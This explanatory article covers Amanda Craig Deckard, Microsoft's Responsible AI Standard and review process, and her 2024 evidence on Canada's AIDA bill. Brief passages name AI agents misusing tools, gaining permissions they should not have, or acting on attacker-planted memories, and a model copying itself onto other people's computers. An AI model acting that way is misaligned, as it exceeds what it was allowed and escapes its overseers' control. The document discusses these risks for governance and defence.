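# Amanda Craig Deckard on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and how it is put into practice

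## Craig Deckard's role and what the Responsible AI Standard requires

Amanda Craig Deckard leads public policy in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. The office writes the company's internal rules for building AI, called the Responsible AI Standard, reviews its riskier projects, and works on laws and standards outside the company. Microsoft launched the first version of the Standard internally in 2019, published a second in June 2022, and has since rebuilt it for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multistep tasks. The Standard binds only Microsoft, but Craig Deckard has drawn on the company's experience to advise others, including a Canadian parliamentary committee. She appears as Amanda Craig in some records of that work.

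### From cybersecurity policy to responsible AI

Craig Deckard told Kathleen Sullivan of Microsoft Research, her host on the 2025 podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, that she had long expected to become a journalist. She studied forced migration at Oxford, earned a law degree at Indiana University, and worked for a trial court in Indiana and a legal service provider in India. She then worked in technology law and policy at a cybersecurity research centre, the US State Department's cyber office and Google.

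She joined Microsoft in 2014 to work on cybersecurity policy and rose to lead the company's global team in that field. *Amanda Craig*, an INSA profile from those years, lists the team's subjects as cloud computing, supply chain risk, critical infrastructure, incident response and artificial intelligence. She later moved to the Office of Responsible AI.

Microsoft and the World Economic Forum both describe Craig Deckard as the leader of Microsoft's responsible AI public policy team, but they give her different titles. Microsoft's staff profile, *Amanda Craig Deckard*, lists her as "Senior Director, Office of Responsible AI", while the Forum's *Amanda Craig* lists her as "General Manager, Responsible AI Public Policy". Neither page is dated, so the Forum's may include a promotion that Microsoft's does not. Her employer's page is the better authority, so Senior Director is the title to use for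 now.

In the podcast she described an office built to work on "defining policy and how to operationalize it at the same time". Its staff write internal policy, ground it in the work of Microsoft's researchers, and work with engineers to make sure the processes and tools exist to apply it at scale. She said she likes problems with real tension on both sides, where the job is to keep working through the tension without expecting to resolve it. Her own team handles Microsoft's contribution to public debates about laws, norms and standards. A Responsible AI Council, led together by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, provides senior oversight of the whole programme, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

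### How the Standard came about

Microsoft set out six principles for AI in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The company's current *Principles and approach* page states each one in a single sentence. The one for fairness is "AI systems should treat all people fairly." An engineer can agree with that and still not know which tests to run or what result would be bad enough to delay a launch.

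The first version of the Standard, from autumn 2019, was internal to Microsoft. A group of researchers, engineers and policy experts then spent a year on the second. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, introduced it to the public in June 2022 in *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (2022). She argued that Microsoft needed such rules because the law had not caught up with AI's particular risks and the company had a responsibility to act in the meantime. She said Microsoft was publishing them to share what it had learned, get feedback and contribute to a wider discussion of norms. Crampton called the Standard a "living document" and expected difficulties in applying it to force changes.

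Some of the Standard's content came from shortcomings in earlier products. In March 2020 an academic study found that speech-to-text systems across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black and African American speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft reviewed its testing and concluded that it had not accounted for how speech varies across backgrounds and regions. It brought in a sociolinguist and began widening its data collection. Crampton gave no figure for how much the gap then narrowed.

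In the other case, Microsoft was withdrawing features of its Azure Face service that inferred people's emotional states, gender, age and other attributes from their faces. Experts inside and outside the company had pointed out that scientists have no agreed definition of emotions. Crampton presented the withdrawal as part of bringing the service into line with the Standard, which requires a system to offer a valid solution to the problem it is meant to solve. This is the clearest sign in her account that the Standard could lead Microsoft to remove product features as well as complete paperwork.

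### Seventeen goals and 87 requirements

Microsoft's published *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (2022) has three levels. Each principle breaks down into goals, the outcomes a team must secure. Most goals break down into numbered requirements, the steps a team must take. The third level is recommended tools and practices, which are optional. In her Canadian evidence of February 2024, Craig Deckard similarly described the Standard as specific goals and requirements for the company's internal teams.

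| Principle | Goals | Numbered requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A1 impact assessment; A2 oversight of significant adverse impacts; A3 fit for purpose; A4 data governance and management; A5 human oversight and control | 26 |
| Transparency | T1 system intelligibility for decision making; T2 communication to stakeholders; T3 disclosure of AI interaction | 14 |
| Fairness | F1 quality of service; F2 allocation of resources and opportunities; F3 minimization of stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs | 25 |
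| Reliability and safety | RS1 reliability and safety guidance; RS2 failures and remediations; RS3 ongoing monitoring, feedback and evaluation | 22 |
| Privacy and security | PS1 Privacy Standard compliance; PS2 Security Policy compliance | none of its own |
| Inclusiveness | I1 Accessibility Standards compliance | none of its own |

The Standard gives each privacy, security and inclusiveness goal only one line, because Microsoft already had company-wide policies on those subjects and the Standard refers to them. Nine of the 17 goals apply to every AI system: all five under accountability, all three under reliability and safety, and T2, on communication. Whether the others apply depends on what the system does. F2, for instance, applies only where a system's output directly affects who gets resources or opportunities in fields such as finance, employment, housing or healthcare.

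Many requirements also have a tag that links them to a piece of evidence. One tag marks what a team must write in its Impact Assessment, the form that records a system's purpose, the people it affects and the harms it might cause. Another marks what belongs in a Transparency Note, a public document for customers. The tag "Ongoing Evaluation Checkpoint" marks tests the team must keep repeating after release.

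### One goal followed through: quality of service

Goal F1 turns the fairness principle into something a team can check. It calls for a system, such as a speech-to-text product, to provide a similar quality of service across demographic groups, and it applies wherever Microsoft could remedy a difference by building the system differently.

The team first lists in the Impact Assessment the groups at risk of worse service in the places where people will use the product (F1.1). It has to consider groups that share one characteristic, such as age, and groups that share several, such as older speakers of a regional dialect. Next, it checks whether its data sets include enough speech from those groups, collects more where they do not, and records what it did (F1.2). It then writes down which components it will test and which metrics and test data it will use (F1.3).

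For each metric, F1.4 requires the team to document any minimum level of performance it wants for all groups and the largest difference between groups it will accept. Microsoft calls these targets Responsible Release Criteria. The Standard does not set values for them, so the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the team decides that the product must transcribe at least 85% of words correctly for every group, with a gap of no more than five percentage points between the best-served and worst-served groups. If the test (F1.5) shows 93% for one group and 82% for another, the product has missed both targets.

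The team must now reassess the design, including the training data and the training algorithm, to raise the weak result and narrow the gap (F1.6). The Standard says that this may appear to affect the system's overall performance and that it is "seldom clear how to make such tradeoffs", so it tells the team to settle the approach with a lawyer. If a difference remains, the team documents any "justifiable factors" behind it, such as background noise (F1.7). It then records the results and decides how often to repeat the test (F1.8). Finally, it tells customers which groups the product may serve below the minimum level, which gaps may exceed the maximum, and what factors account for them, by publishing this information (F1.9). The information goes into the Transparency Note if outside customers build their own products on the service.

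The process produces a long paper trail. Its most useful feature is that the team must commit to a target number before it sees the result, though the team chooses that number. If the product misses the target, F1 requires the team to rework, explain and disclose, but does not forbid release. A5, the goal on human oversight, is a little stricter because a team that misses its criteria must agree a plan for managing the gap with the reviewers named in its Impact Assessment. Whether anyone stops a weak product therefore depends heavily on those reviewers, and on the Office of Responsible AI in the cases that reach it.

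The fairness goal on stereotyping and demeaning outputs, F3, is looser still. It requires an evaluation plan and design changes to reduce the risk, but no release criteria. Microsoft acknowledged in the standard that methods for reducing these harms lagged behind methods for closing gaps in service quality. This weakness was tolerable in a standard aimed mainly at systems that classify, transcribe or rank. Five months after publication, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and systems that describe people in free text became the industry's main business.

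### What has replaced version 2

Version 2 is no longer the current Standard. Microsoft announced in its Transparency Report of 1 September 2026 that it had "re-engineered" the Standard over the previous year. Earlier steps led up to this change. In 2023 Microsoft formalised a set of generative AI requirements based on the Standard. In 2024 and 2025 it added guidance on newer capabilities such as persistent memory and agents that operate a computer. It also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for models whose capabilities could be misused to threaten national security or public safety on a large scale.

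Microsoft says it started afresh because what the rules covered had changed. Teams used to assess a single model, its training data and a defined use, roughly as in the case of the speech-to-text team above. An agent may combine several models with outside tools, stored memories and permissions to act, and the risk depends on how those parts interact over time. Microsoft concedes that one-off assessments and tests of individual models work less well on such systems.

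The new Standard therefore sorts duties by Microsoft's role. A Developer Chapter covers the AI Microsoft builds, with separate requirements for models, platform services that customers build on, and finished applications. A Deployer Chapter, the Standard's first, covers applications that Microsoft takes from other companies and provides to its employees or the public. People outside Microsoft are also debating who is responsible for what along that chain, and Craig Deckard spoke on the question at a European data protection congress in 2025, according to *Amanda Craig Deckard*, a speaker page from the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

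The Developer Chapter sets core requirements that always apply to a given type of technology, and scenario requirements that are added in particular cases. The first core requirement is to "know" the technology, which means working out whether it has capabilities or uses that call for more scrutiny. One scenario is agentic AI, for which Microsoft has also introduced a form of threat modelling. A team looks in advance for dangers such as an agent misusing a tool, gaining permissions it should not have, or acting on false information that an attacker has planted in its memory. Related security rules cover agents' identities, logging and reliable shutdown. Another scenario is open-ended conversation with systems that remember and adapt to the user, where Microsoft requires techniques to prevent human-like behaviour and limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards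 for young people. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), a main purpose of this design is to let the company revise the scenario rules without reopening the rest.

The standard's relation to the law has also changed. Crampton defended the 2022 version as a way to fill a gap that legislators had left. Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws for the new version, which was partly meant to help teams keep up with them.

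The six principles and the special review of sensitive uses remain. Much else is hard to compare, because the 2022 document set out the requirements one by one and the Transparency Report describes the new architecture without doing so. The 2022 document still gives outsiders the best idea of how detailed the rules are, but it is no longer a reliable guide to what a Microsoft team must do.

Both forms of the Standard bind the people who build and deploy AI at Microsoft. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) instead describes how the company's own models should behave, with human control as the central concern. The company released the 37-page draft for public consultation in September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reported that the code is to guide model development from 2027.

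## How impact assessments and sensitive-use reviews work

Microsoft decides how closely to examine an AI project largely from the Impact Assessment, which the team building the system writes. If the answers reveal a Sensitive Use, one that could seriously affect people's opportunities, safety or rights, the team must report the project to the Office of Responsible AI for further review. The requirement numbers below come from the 2022 version of the Standard, but the tests for a Sensitive Use have barely changed since.

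### When an assessment is due and who approves it

A team completes the assessment early, typically while it is still defining the product's purpose (A1.1). Before development starts, the team must have the assessment reviewed and get all required approvals (A1.2). Microsoft lets each part of the company identify the reviewers through its own compliance process, so the Office of Responsible AI does not have to approve every project. The team updates the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage (A1.3).

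For sign-off, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) requires at least that the team's product or program manager verify that the form is complete. Reviewers also confirm that people with different expertise, such as engineers, designers and data scientists, worked on it.

### What the team writes

The team first describes in plain language the system, its purpose, the places and languages it will cover, and its intended uses. For each intended use, the team explains why the system is a valid solution to the problem, lists the people it may affect, and describes the benefits and harms for each. The team also names demographic groups that may need attention under the fairness goals, and rates how difficult the task is, how unpredictable the setting is, and how much control people will keep.

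Next, the team lists the ways the system could cause harm through its known limitations, predictable failures and possible misuse. The team then describes the data the system needs, gathers all the harms into one table, and matches them to goals in the Standard or to other safeguards.

In the guide that accompanies the template, Microsoft (2022) tells teams to begin by brainstorming every way someone could use the system, "no matter how outlandish". It suggests thinking like a hacker and imagining a very negative news story about the product. The team then sorts these uses.

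| Category | What it covers | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A use the team designs and tests for | Assesses it in full |
| Unsupported use | A foreseeable use the team did not design or test for, or one Microsoft advises against | Lists it in the assessment and tells customers about the limitation |
| Misuse | A harmful or mistaken use, deliberate or not | Describes who could suffer and how |
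| Restricted Use | A use on which the Office of Responsible AI has placed specific limits | Follows the limits |
| Sensitive Use | A use or misuse that meets at least one of three triggers | Reports it to the Office of Responsible AI |

These categories overlap. The guide's example is a fictional system that predicts how long hospital patients will stay, intended for allocating beds and scheduling nurses. An insurer using the predictions to refuse payment for longer stays would be an unsupported use, and a staff member hacking the system to change nurses' shifts would be misuse. The fictional team finds no Restricted Uses but classes all these uses as sensitive and submits the system for review. A team therefore cannot avoid a review by declaring a dangerous use unsupported.

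Teams first check for Restricted Uses (A2.1). Because the Office of Responsible AI changes the list of these uses from time to time, teams must consult it whenever they complete or review an assessment. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, filed in April 2025, keeps the same basic distinctions.

### The three Sensitive Use triggers

The team must then consider whether use or misuse of the system could do any of the following (A2.2):

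- affect someone's legal status or rights, or their access to credit, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare, including the terms on which they get it;
- cause someone significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict or undermine someone's ability to realise their human rights.

This threshold is low because a possible effect is enough, and Microsoft says in the template that AI can affect nearly every internationally recognised human right. Taken literally, the triggers would cover a very large share of its products, so how many are reviewed depends heavily on what teams consider plausible. The current criteria, in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), refer to "foreseeable" use or misuse, which narrows the test a little.

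### What happens after a report

Teams should report a Sensitive Use as early as possible. Specialists in the Office of Responsible AI then work through the case with the product team. Their backgrounds include engineering, law, social science and international relations. They can also call on a Sensitive Uses Panel of Microsoft experts in fields such as human rights and privacy. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the review results in requirements that often go beyond the Standard's general ones.

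Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiology report, is an example of those extra requirements. The main danger was a draft that did not match the radiologist's findings. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and blocked drafts from a patient's record until the radiologist had approved them. It also added a way to report problems and documented the feature's limits. More than 100 radiologists tried it on 40,000 reports in a private preview. By the end of the later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits. These rates are encouraging but don't measure accuracy, since a busy radiologist may approve a mistaken draft. Microsoft recognises this kind of over-reliance as a common concern in its health reviews.

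If a sensitive system later fails to meet its release criteria for human oversight or for helping people interpret its outputs, the team must consult the Office as well as its usual reviewers (A5.7 and T1.6).

Teams recheck their systems against both sets of definitions at least once a year. They report any Sensitive Uses and notify the Office of any Restricted Uses (A2.3). A product can change category even if its code stays the same. For instance, when the European Union's AI Act banned practices such as social scoring, Microsoft created new Restricted Uses to match and sent its engineering teams a questionnaire about systems already on the market.

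### An illustrative case: ranking job applicants

Suppose a Microsoft team plans a tool that ranks job applicants. The questions here come from the template, but the answers are invented.

The team states that recruiters at a large company will use the ranking to decide whom to interview (1.8). To show that the tool is fit for this purpose, the team needs evidence that highly ranked people do the job well, not merely that they resemble past recruits (2.1). It lists recruiters, hiring managers and applicants as stakeholders. Recruiters may save time, but a qualified applicant may lose the chance of an interview without knowing why (2.2).

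Two goals that cover only certain systems clearly apply here. T1, on making a system's behaviour intelligible, applies because recruiters will use the output to make decisions about people. F2, on the fair allocation of opportunities, applies because the output affects access to employment. Under F2 the team gives priority to women, among other groups (2.4). Microsoft's guide gives a similar example, a résumé scanner that favours men because its makers trained it on historical data.

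For the role of humans, the team selects the option that requires a person's approval before the system can proceed (2.7). It finds no Restricted Use (3.1). It lists deciding which current employees to dismiss as an unsupported use (3.2) and weak performance on unusual career histories as a limitation (3.3). A false negative would be a strong applicant whom the tool ranks too low to get an interview (3.4). An applicant could misuse the tool by copying phrases from the job advertisement into a résumé (3.5).

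The team then answers yes to question 3.6, because employment is listed in the first trigger, and must report the tool to the Office of Responsible AI. The recruiter's final say does not change this, because a ranking can still affect who gets an interview, but human control may well influence what the reviewers require.

### Police and prison requests for face recognition

Microsoft's training module *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a real case in which the review divided one customer's request into parts. A law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities during traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. A Microsoft employee submitted all three uses for review.

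The Sensitive Uses Working Group of Aether, an internal committee that advised Microsoft's senior leaders on AI, made the decisions. It refused to support the traffic stops because it judged that neither the technology nor the conditions around it were mature enough to limit the harm from the system's mistakes. The module cites research showing that AI is more likely to misidentify women and minorities, and warns of wrongful arrests. After Microsoft explained its concerns, the agency dropped that part of the plan.

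The working group did allow a proof of concept inside prisons. Its conditions included human control over the system, staff training, and continuing feedback between the agency and Microsoft. The agency also had to return to Microsoft before extending the system to other uses.

The module describes an older committee structure, in which difficult cases could go from the working group to the full Aether Committee and then to the senior leadership team. It also uses older names for the triggers, such as "denial of consequential services". Microsoft's recent reports describe a review led by the Office of Responsible AI. The case is good evidence that reviewers have turned down business, though Microsoft does not name the agency, give the date or report how the prison trial went.

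Microsoft's 2022 withdrawal of the features that inferred emotion, gender and age from faces concerned the product itself rather than one customer's plans. Under goal A3, if evidence shows that a system does not suit an intended use, the team must stop presenting it for that use and warn current customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system (A3.7). The guide argues that a smile in a photograph does not realistically represent emotion, because emotion is an internal state. Its objection to estimating age from a face is narrower, namely that such a system is unsuitable for checking whether a buyer is legally old enough for controlled substances.

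Microsoft still sells face recognition as a "limited access" service. Customers need its approval to use the service, and government agencies must meet strict criteria.

### Caseload and the internal workflow tool

The Sensitive Uses team has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. More than 450 of them, nearly a quarter, came between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or similarly autonomous systems, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers. Microsoft put the share of cases involving generative AI of any kind at 77% in 2024.

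Generative AI products also go through a separate and much larger review before release. Microsoft counted nearly 2,500 such cases in the year to June 2026, compared with more than 1,300 in calendar year 2024.

To handle this volume, Microsoft launched an internal workflow tool in 2024 that gathers the Standard's requirements in one place. A dashboard added that September tracks which parts of the company use the tool and whether they have completed their requirements. Microsoft has since revised its rules for sorting projects by risk. Employees now answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that match their answers. This should make it harder for a team to rationalize a lower risk level, provided that it describes the product accurately.

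### What outsiders can verify

The people who want to release a product also make the first judgement about whether it needs extra scrutiny. That scrutiny brings more questions and possibly more work, so they have a reason to decide against it. The caseload figures don't show how often teams fail to submit cases they should have, because they include only submitted cases.

Microsoft has several internal safeguards against this problem. Other employees review the assessment, the yearly check offers a second chance to catch mistakes, and experts examine generative AI products before release. The company trains sales staff as well as engineers to flag sensitive cases, and it recently updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. It also says it has added quality control to the sorting of projects by risk. These measures make honest oversights more likely to be caught, but they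 give outsiders no way to test the result.

Outsiders also can't learn much from individual decisions. Microsoft selects and publishes a handful of case studies each year, and those in its recent transparency reports describe products it later released with safeguards. The training module says that Microsoft has sometimes advised teams not to proceed, and Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* relayed a similar claim from the company in 2023. The module does not say how many projects reviewers have stopped. Microsoft holds that these cases depend on their particular facts and need tailored guidance. That is a fair reason not to reduce them to a checklist, but the company could still publish a yearly count of refusals.

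Outsiders can check some things. Anyone can read the 2022 Standard, template and guide, although Microsoft left the list of Restricted Uses out of that release. Customers can also check whether a promised safeguard exists. For example, they can test Microsoft's claim that Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, needs a user's explicit approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission in the original instructions.

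The strongest outside check is certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. An independent auditor certified Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2025, and Microsoft now also lists Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, as certified. Certification is evidence that Microsoft has a working management system for these products, but it does not establish that a team classified a given use correctly or that reviewers made the right decision about it.

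### The Israeli military's use of Azure

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said that its standard terms of service prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians.

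On 25 September, Brad Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance* reports that the evidence supporting the press reports included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft withdrew specified subscriptions, and Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had backed up its data before losing access, according to Lawfare.

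Microsoft cited its terms of service to justify the decision. Public sources do not show whether anyone had reported this work as a Sensitive Use, so the case cannot be treated as a failed review or as proof that no review took place.

Whether the Standard should have caught the problem depends on what Microsoft supplied. The Standard covers Microsoft's AI systems, and ordinary cloud storage is not one, so keeping recordings on Azure fell outside the rules, whatever the recordings contained. The AI services are a harder case. A team building such a service has to consider how people might misuse it, but the guide allows the makers of a general platform to work from one or a few example uses. They could therefore complete the assessment properly without considering this customer.

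Custom work is different, because Microsoft employees know the customer and its purpose, as they did with the police requests. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*, the *Guardian* found that Microsoft helped the unit collect and store calls, which the unit kept in a closed-off Azure environment and analysed with AI. If employees tailored any of the AI for that purpose, they had strong grounds for a Sensitive Use report under the human rights trigger.

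For customers who build their own systems on its general services, Microsoft relies mainly on contracts. Its code of conduct for AI services requires customers to adopt practices such as human oversight and forbids them to inflict harm. Its guidance on shared responsibility makes customers answerable for using AI outputs appropriately. A contract gives Microsoft grounds to act once it knows of a breach, but in this case it opened the formal review only after journalists had reported one.

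Microsoft announced further changes in June 2026, when the outside investigation ended. Daniel Edelson reported on the Israeli news site ynet, in *After the storm over the IDF and 8200* (2026), that the company would tighten its human rights controls, check its work with security agencies worldwide more strictly and open new channels for employees to raise concerns. These measures address the gap more directly than a longer Impact Assessment would, because they involve checking the customer as well as the technology.

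## Her 2024 evidence to Canada's Parliament on regulating by risk

On 7 February 2024, Craig Deckard asked Canadian MPs to change a bill that would have become the country's first law specifically on AI. She supported regulation but argued that the bill treated harmless and dangerous systems too much alike. The official transcript, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2024), lists her as Amanda Craig. John Weigelt, Microsoft Canada's national technology officer, appeared with her, as did witnesses from Amazon Web Services, Google and Meta.

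### What the bill proposed

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was one part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten federal privacy law. Most of the duties in the version introduced in June 2022 applied to "high-impact systems", which the government was to define later by regulation. In November 2023 the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the committee a set of amendments from his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023). In *Key Features And Implications Of ISED's Sweeping Amendments*, the law firm Osler (2024) called them a "wholesale change" to the original framework.

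Under the amendments, a system was high-impact if any of its intended uses fell into one of seven classes:

- decisions about employment, such as hiring, pay and dismissal;
- decisions about whether to provide services to an individual, at what cost and in what order of priority;
- processing biometric information to identify people without their consent, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind;
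- moderating or ranking content on search engines and social media;
- healthcare and emergency services, except for medical devices that other law already covered;
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them;
- helping police officers do their work.

The amendments also created a category of general-purpose systems, meaning those designed for use in many fields and for many purposes, including ones the developer had not foreseen. A system could be both general-purpose and high-impact. The pre-release duties for the two categories overlapped but were not the same.

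| Duty before release | General-purpose system | High-impact system |
|---|---|---|
| Assess foreseeable harms, reduce the risks and test the safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Build in features for human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Show that the system is reliable and robust | Not listed | Yes |
| Prepare an operating manual | Not listed | Yes |
| Make AI-generated content identifiable | Yes | Not listed |
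| Have a qualified third party assess compliance | Yes | Not listed |

After release, the operator of either kind of system had to keep checking its safeguards. If the system caused serious harm, or its safeguards against serious harm did not work, the operator had to stop running it, fix the problem and report to a new AI and Data Commissioner.

### Mortgages and delivery routes

Craig Deckard recommended defining high-impact AI more narrowly, matching the requirements to the level of risk, and rethinking enforcement, including criminal penalties. To illustrate the first two, she said AIDA would apply the same rules to AI that approves mortgages and AI that plans package delivery routes.

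That example does not fit the amendments well. Mortgage approval clearly belongs in the second class, which covers services to individuals. Logistics was not on the list, as Hemmadi (2024) noted in *Tech giants to Ottawa*, a news report on the hearing. A regulator might have argued that software deciding whose parcel arrives first sets priorities among individuals, but ordinary route planning is hard to fit into that class.

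A low-risk product could still have come under the bill's rules for general-purpose systems. Rick Perkins, a Conservative MP, raised this with the example of a seafood company that uses AI to tell surf clams from scallops. Craig Deckard replied that this was her point, because the bill defined general-purpose systems so broadly that low-risk technology could be included. But the definition depended on how many purposes a system was designed for, and a clam sorter or a dedicated route planner has only one.

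Her concern makes more sense for a restaurant chain that uses a general AI model to manage its stock, which is close to another of her examples. Even then, the duties before release would have fallen first on the company that put the model on the market. Microsoft sells such models, so it had a direct interest in this.

Her argument was stronger on third-party assessment than on delivery routes. The amendments required the developer of a general-purpose system to have an assessment before release, even if customers would use the system only for trivial work, but did not require one for a system built solely to approve mortgages. In at least this important respect, the amendments were out of proportion to risk.

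Other critics gave better examples of overreach. Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services asked whether autocorrect would become high-impact when a police officer used it to fill out a traffic ticket. It probably would, given how the police class was worded. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) Amendment Feedback* (2024) objected that the word "services" was too broad.

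The government's answer to her second recommendation was that duties would scale with risk, so a low-risk use within a class would need very little mitigation. The amendments let regulations treat categories of system differently, and companies could consider their size and risks when designing their internal accountability rules. But much of this depended on regulations that nobody had written. Craig Deckard wanted Parliament to settle more of it in the Act, which would have let businesses know their duties sooner.

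Part of her argument was that smaller firms would spend scarce money and staff on assessing low-risk systems. ITIF, a think tank that preferred existing laws to broad new AI rules, cited a European estimate of up to €400,000 in compliance costs for a small business with one high-risk system in its *Comments to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2024). The boundary of the high-risk category therefore matters, but the estimate doesn't measure what a low-risk system would have cost under AIDA. She also warned that the bill could dampen research, though any effect would have been indirect because the amendments applied only once a system reached the market or went into use.

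### Microsoft's categories as triggers for a law

Francesco Sorbara, a Liberal MP, asked how to separate high-impact from low-impact systems without wasting effort on the latter. Craig Deckard answered by describing Microsoft's three categories of Sensitive Use, which cover effects on life opportunities, physical or psychological safety, and human rights. She suggested that lawmakers could use a similar framework to think about "triggers for higher risk" and then list specific uses, such as those in education and employment.

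She did not ask Parliament to copy Microsoft's wording, which would have worked against her first recommendation. Her third category, any system that affects human rights, is wider than all seven of AIDA's classes. She also mentioned education and critical infrastructure, neither of which had its own class in the amendments.

At Microsoft, a trigger sends a project to specialists who can decide how much extra work it needs, whereas under AIDA it would have imposed legal duties backed by penalties. A company can use a broad trigger because people then judge each case. A legislature that wants to spare low-risk systems needs either a narrower trigger or a regulator with similar discretion.

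Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois asked whether the categories covered disinformation and electoral interference. Craig Deckard replied that disinformation could certainly fit under psychological harm or human rights. On that view, some systems that rank and moderate online content would count as high-risk. Rachel Curran of Meta, by contrast, asked the committee to take content moderation out of the high-impact list and leave it to a separate bill on online harms.

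Craig Deckard also supported a list of high-impact uses that could grow, provided that each addition went through the same risk analysis and met a set threshold. The amendments already required the government to consider the severity and extent of possible harm, the circumstances of the people affected, and whether another law dealt with the problem before changing the list, but they set no minimum level of harm. Curran and Google's Jeanette Patell also called for a threshold of harm. A threshold was the most practical of the companies' proposals, because Parliament could have added one without redesigning the bill.

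A list of uses can miss dangers that come from a model's capabilities. A model that can copy itself onto other people's computers, for example, may be dangerous whatever its owner intends to use it for. Another witness in the committee's study, whose evidence appears on openparliament.ca, wanted the schedule to include capabilities as well, such as autonomous self-improvement. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of AI regulation, urged Parliament to pass AIDA soon but to add systemic harms and a registry of large models. When Garon asked about a registry, Foster replied for Amazon that it would not show whether a model worked properly in a particular use.

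Microsoft's delegation partly accepted the argument about capabilities. Perkins asked whether the government should be able to regulate by computing power, and Weigelt advised MPs to look at what models can do instead. Nobody at the hearing explained how a test based on capabilities would fit with Craig Deckard's use-based triggers.

### Seven years of preparation

Iqwinder Gaheer, another Liberal MP, asked whether the amendments were specific enough for Microsoft to plan its compliance and whether its existing practices already met them. Craig Deckard said the amendments provided a high-level structure, but companies needed more detail on how to demonstrate compliance, especially in an audit. She said Microsoft had worked on internal AI governance for seven years and could use its Responsible AI Standard as a starting point. Many other organisations had spent less time on the problem or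 had fewer resources, she said, so certainty would be very valuable to them.

Curran, who answered next, said, "I think Amanda is being very diplomatic," and argued that AIDA went well beyond the EU's law. She said all the companies present could afford to comply, but that costs would be very high and some products might not launch in Canada. IT Business, a Canadian trade publication, wrote that "a mask dropped" during the exchange.

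Curran, the other witness, preferred the original 2022 bill, which left most details to later regulation, because Canada could then wait for international agreement. But Craig Deckard wanted more certainty, along with a process for updating the rules. Firms cannot plan around regulations that do not yet exist, though detail written into a statute quickly becomes outdated.

Her concern for smaller firms went partly against Microsoft's interests, since rules that only large companies can afford to follow usually protect them from competition. But Microsoft also sells AI to smaller businesses, and it would lose sales if they were too worried about the law to buy.

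### Did AIDA go further than the EU?

Craig Deckard told the committee that a comparison by Osler had found 11 examples of AIDA going further than the EU's AI Act. She offered to submit the comparison but did not go through the examples. European negotiators had agreed on the Act two months earlier, but it did not become law until summer 2024.

AIDA's third-party assessment requirement supports her claim, because the EU imposes no such general requirement on general-purpose AI and lets the makers of most high-risk systems assess their own systems. Sookman (2023), in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0*, also concluded that the amended bill would regulate some general-purpose systems more heavily than the EU would. AIDA's class for moderating and ranking online content also supports her claim, since the EU's high-risk list has no equivalent.

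But counting only the places where Canada was stricter doesn't tell us which law was stricter overall. The EU Act bans some practices outright, whereas AIDA had no comparable list of bans. The EU Act applies to public authorities, whereas AIDA exempted federal government institutions. The EU's high-risk list also covers education, critical infrastructure and migration.

Outside opinion was divided. CIPPIC's *Planned Obsolescence*, from a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, found the Canadian bill weaker than the EU's proposal and argued that it should be more prescriptive. A 2024 journal article, *The Canadian AIDA and the EU AI Act*, concluded that the November amendments and the final EU text had brought the two closer, though differences remained. Craig Deckard was right that Canada was about to create some requirements of its own. Her broader warning was that Canadian businesses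 using lower-risk AI could face a heavier regime than anywhere else in the world. Whether they would depended on how the government used its power to scale those requirements.

### Criminal penalties

Her third recommendation concerned penalties that she called "unlike any other jurisdiction in the OECD", the group of mostly wealthy democracies. AIDA provided for administrative fines, prosecutions for breaking its regulatory duties, and separate criminal offences, according to Mondaq's *Primer on AI Regulation in Canada*. One offence was releasing a system that went on to cause serious harm, while knowing that this was likely or being reckless about the risk. A company could be fined up to 5% of its global revenue, and an individual could go to prison.

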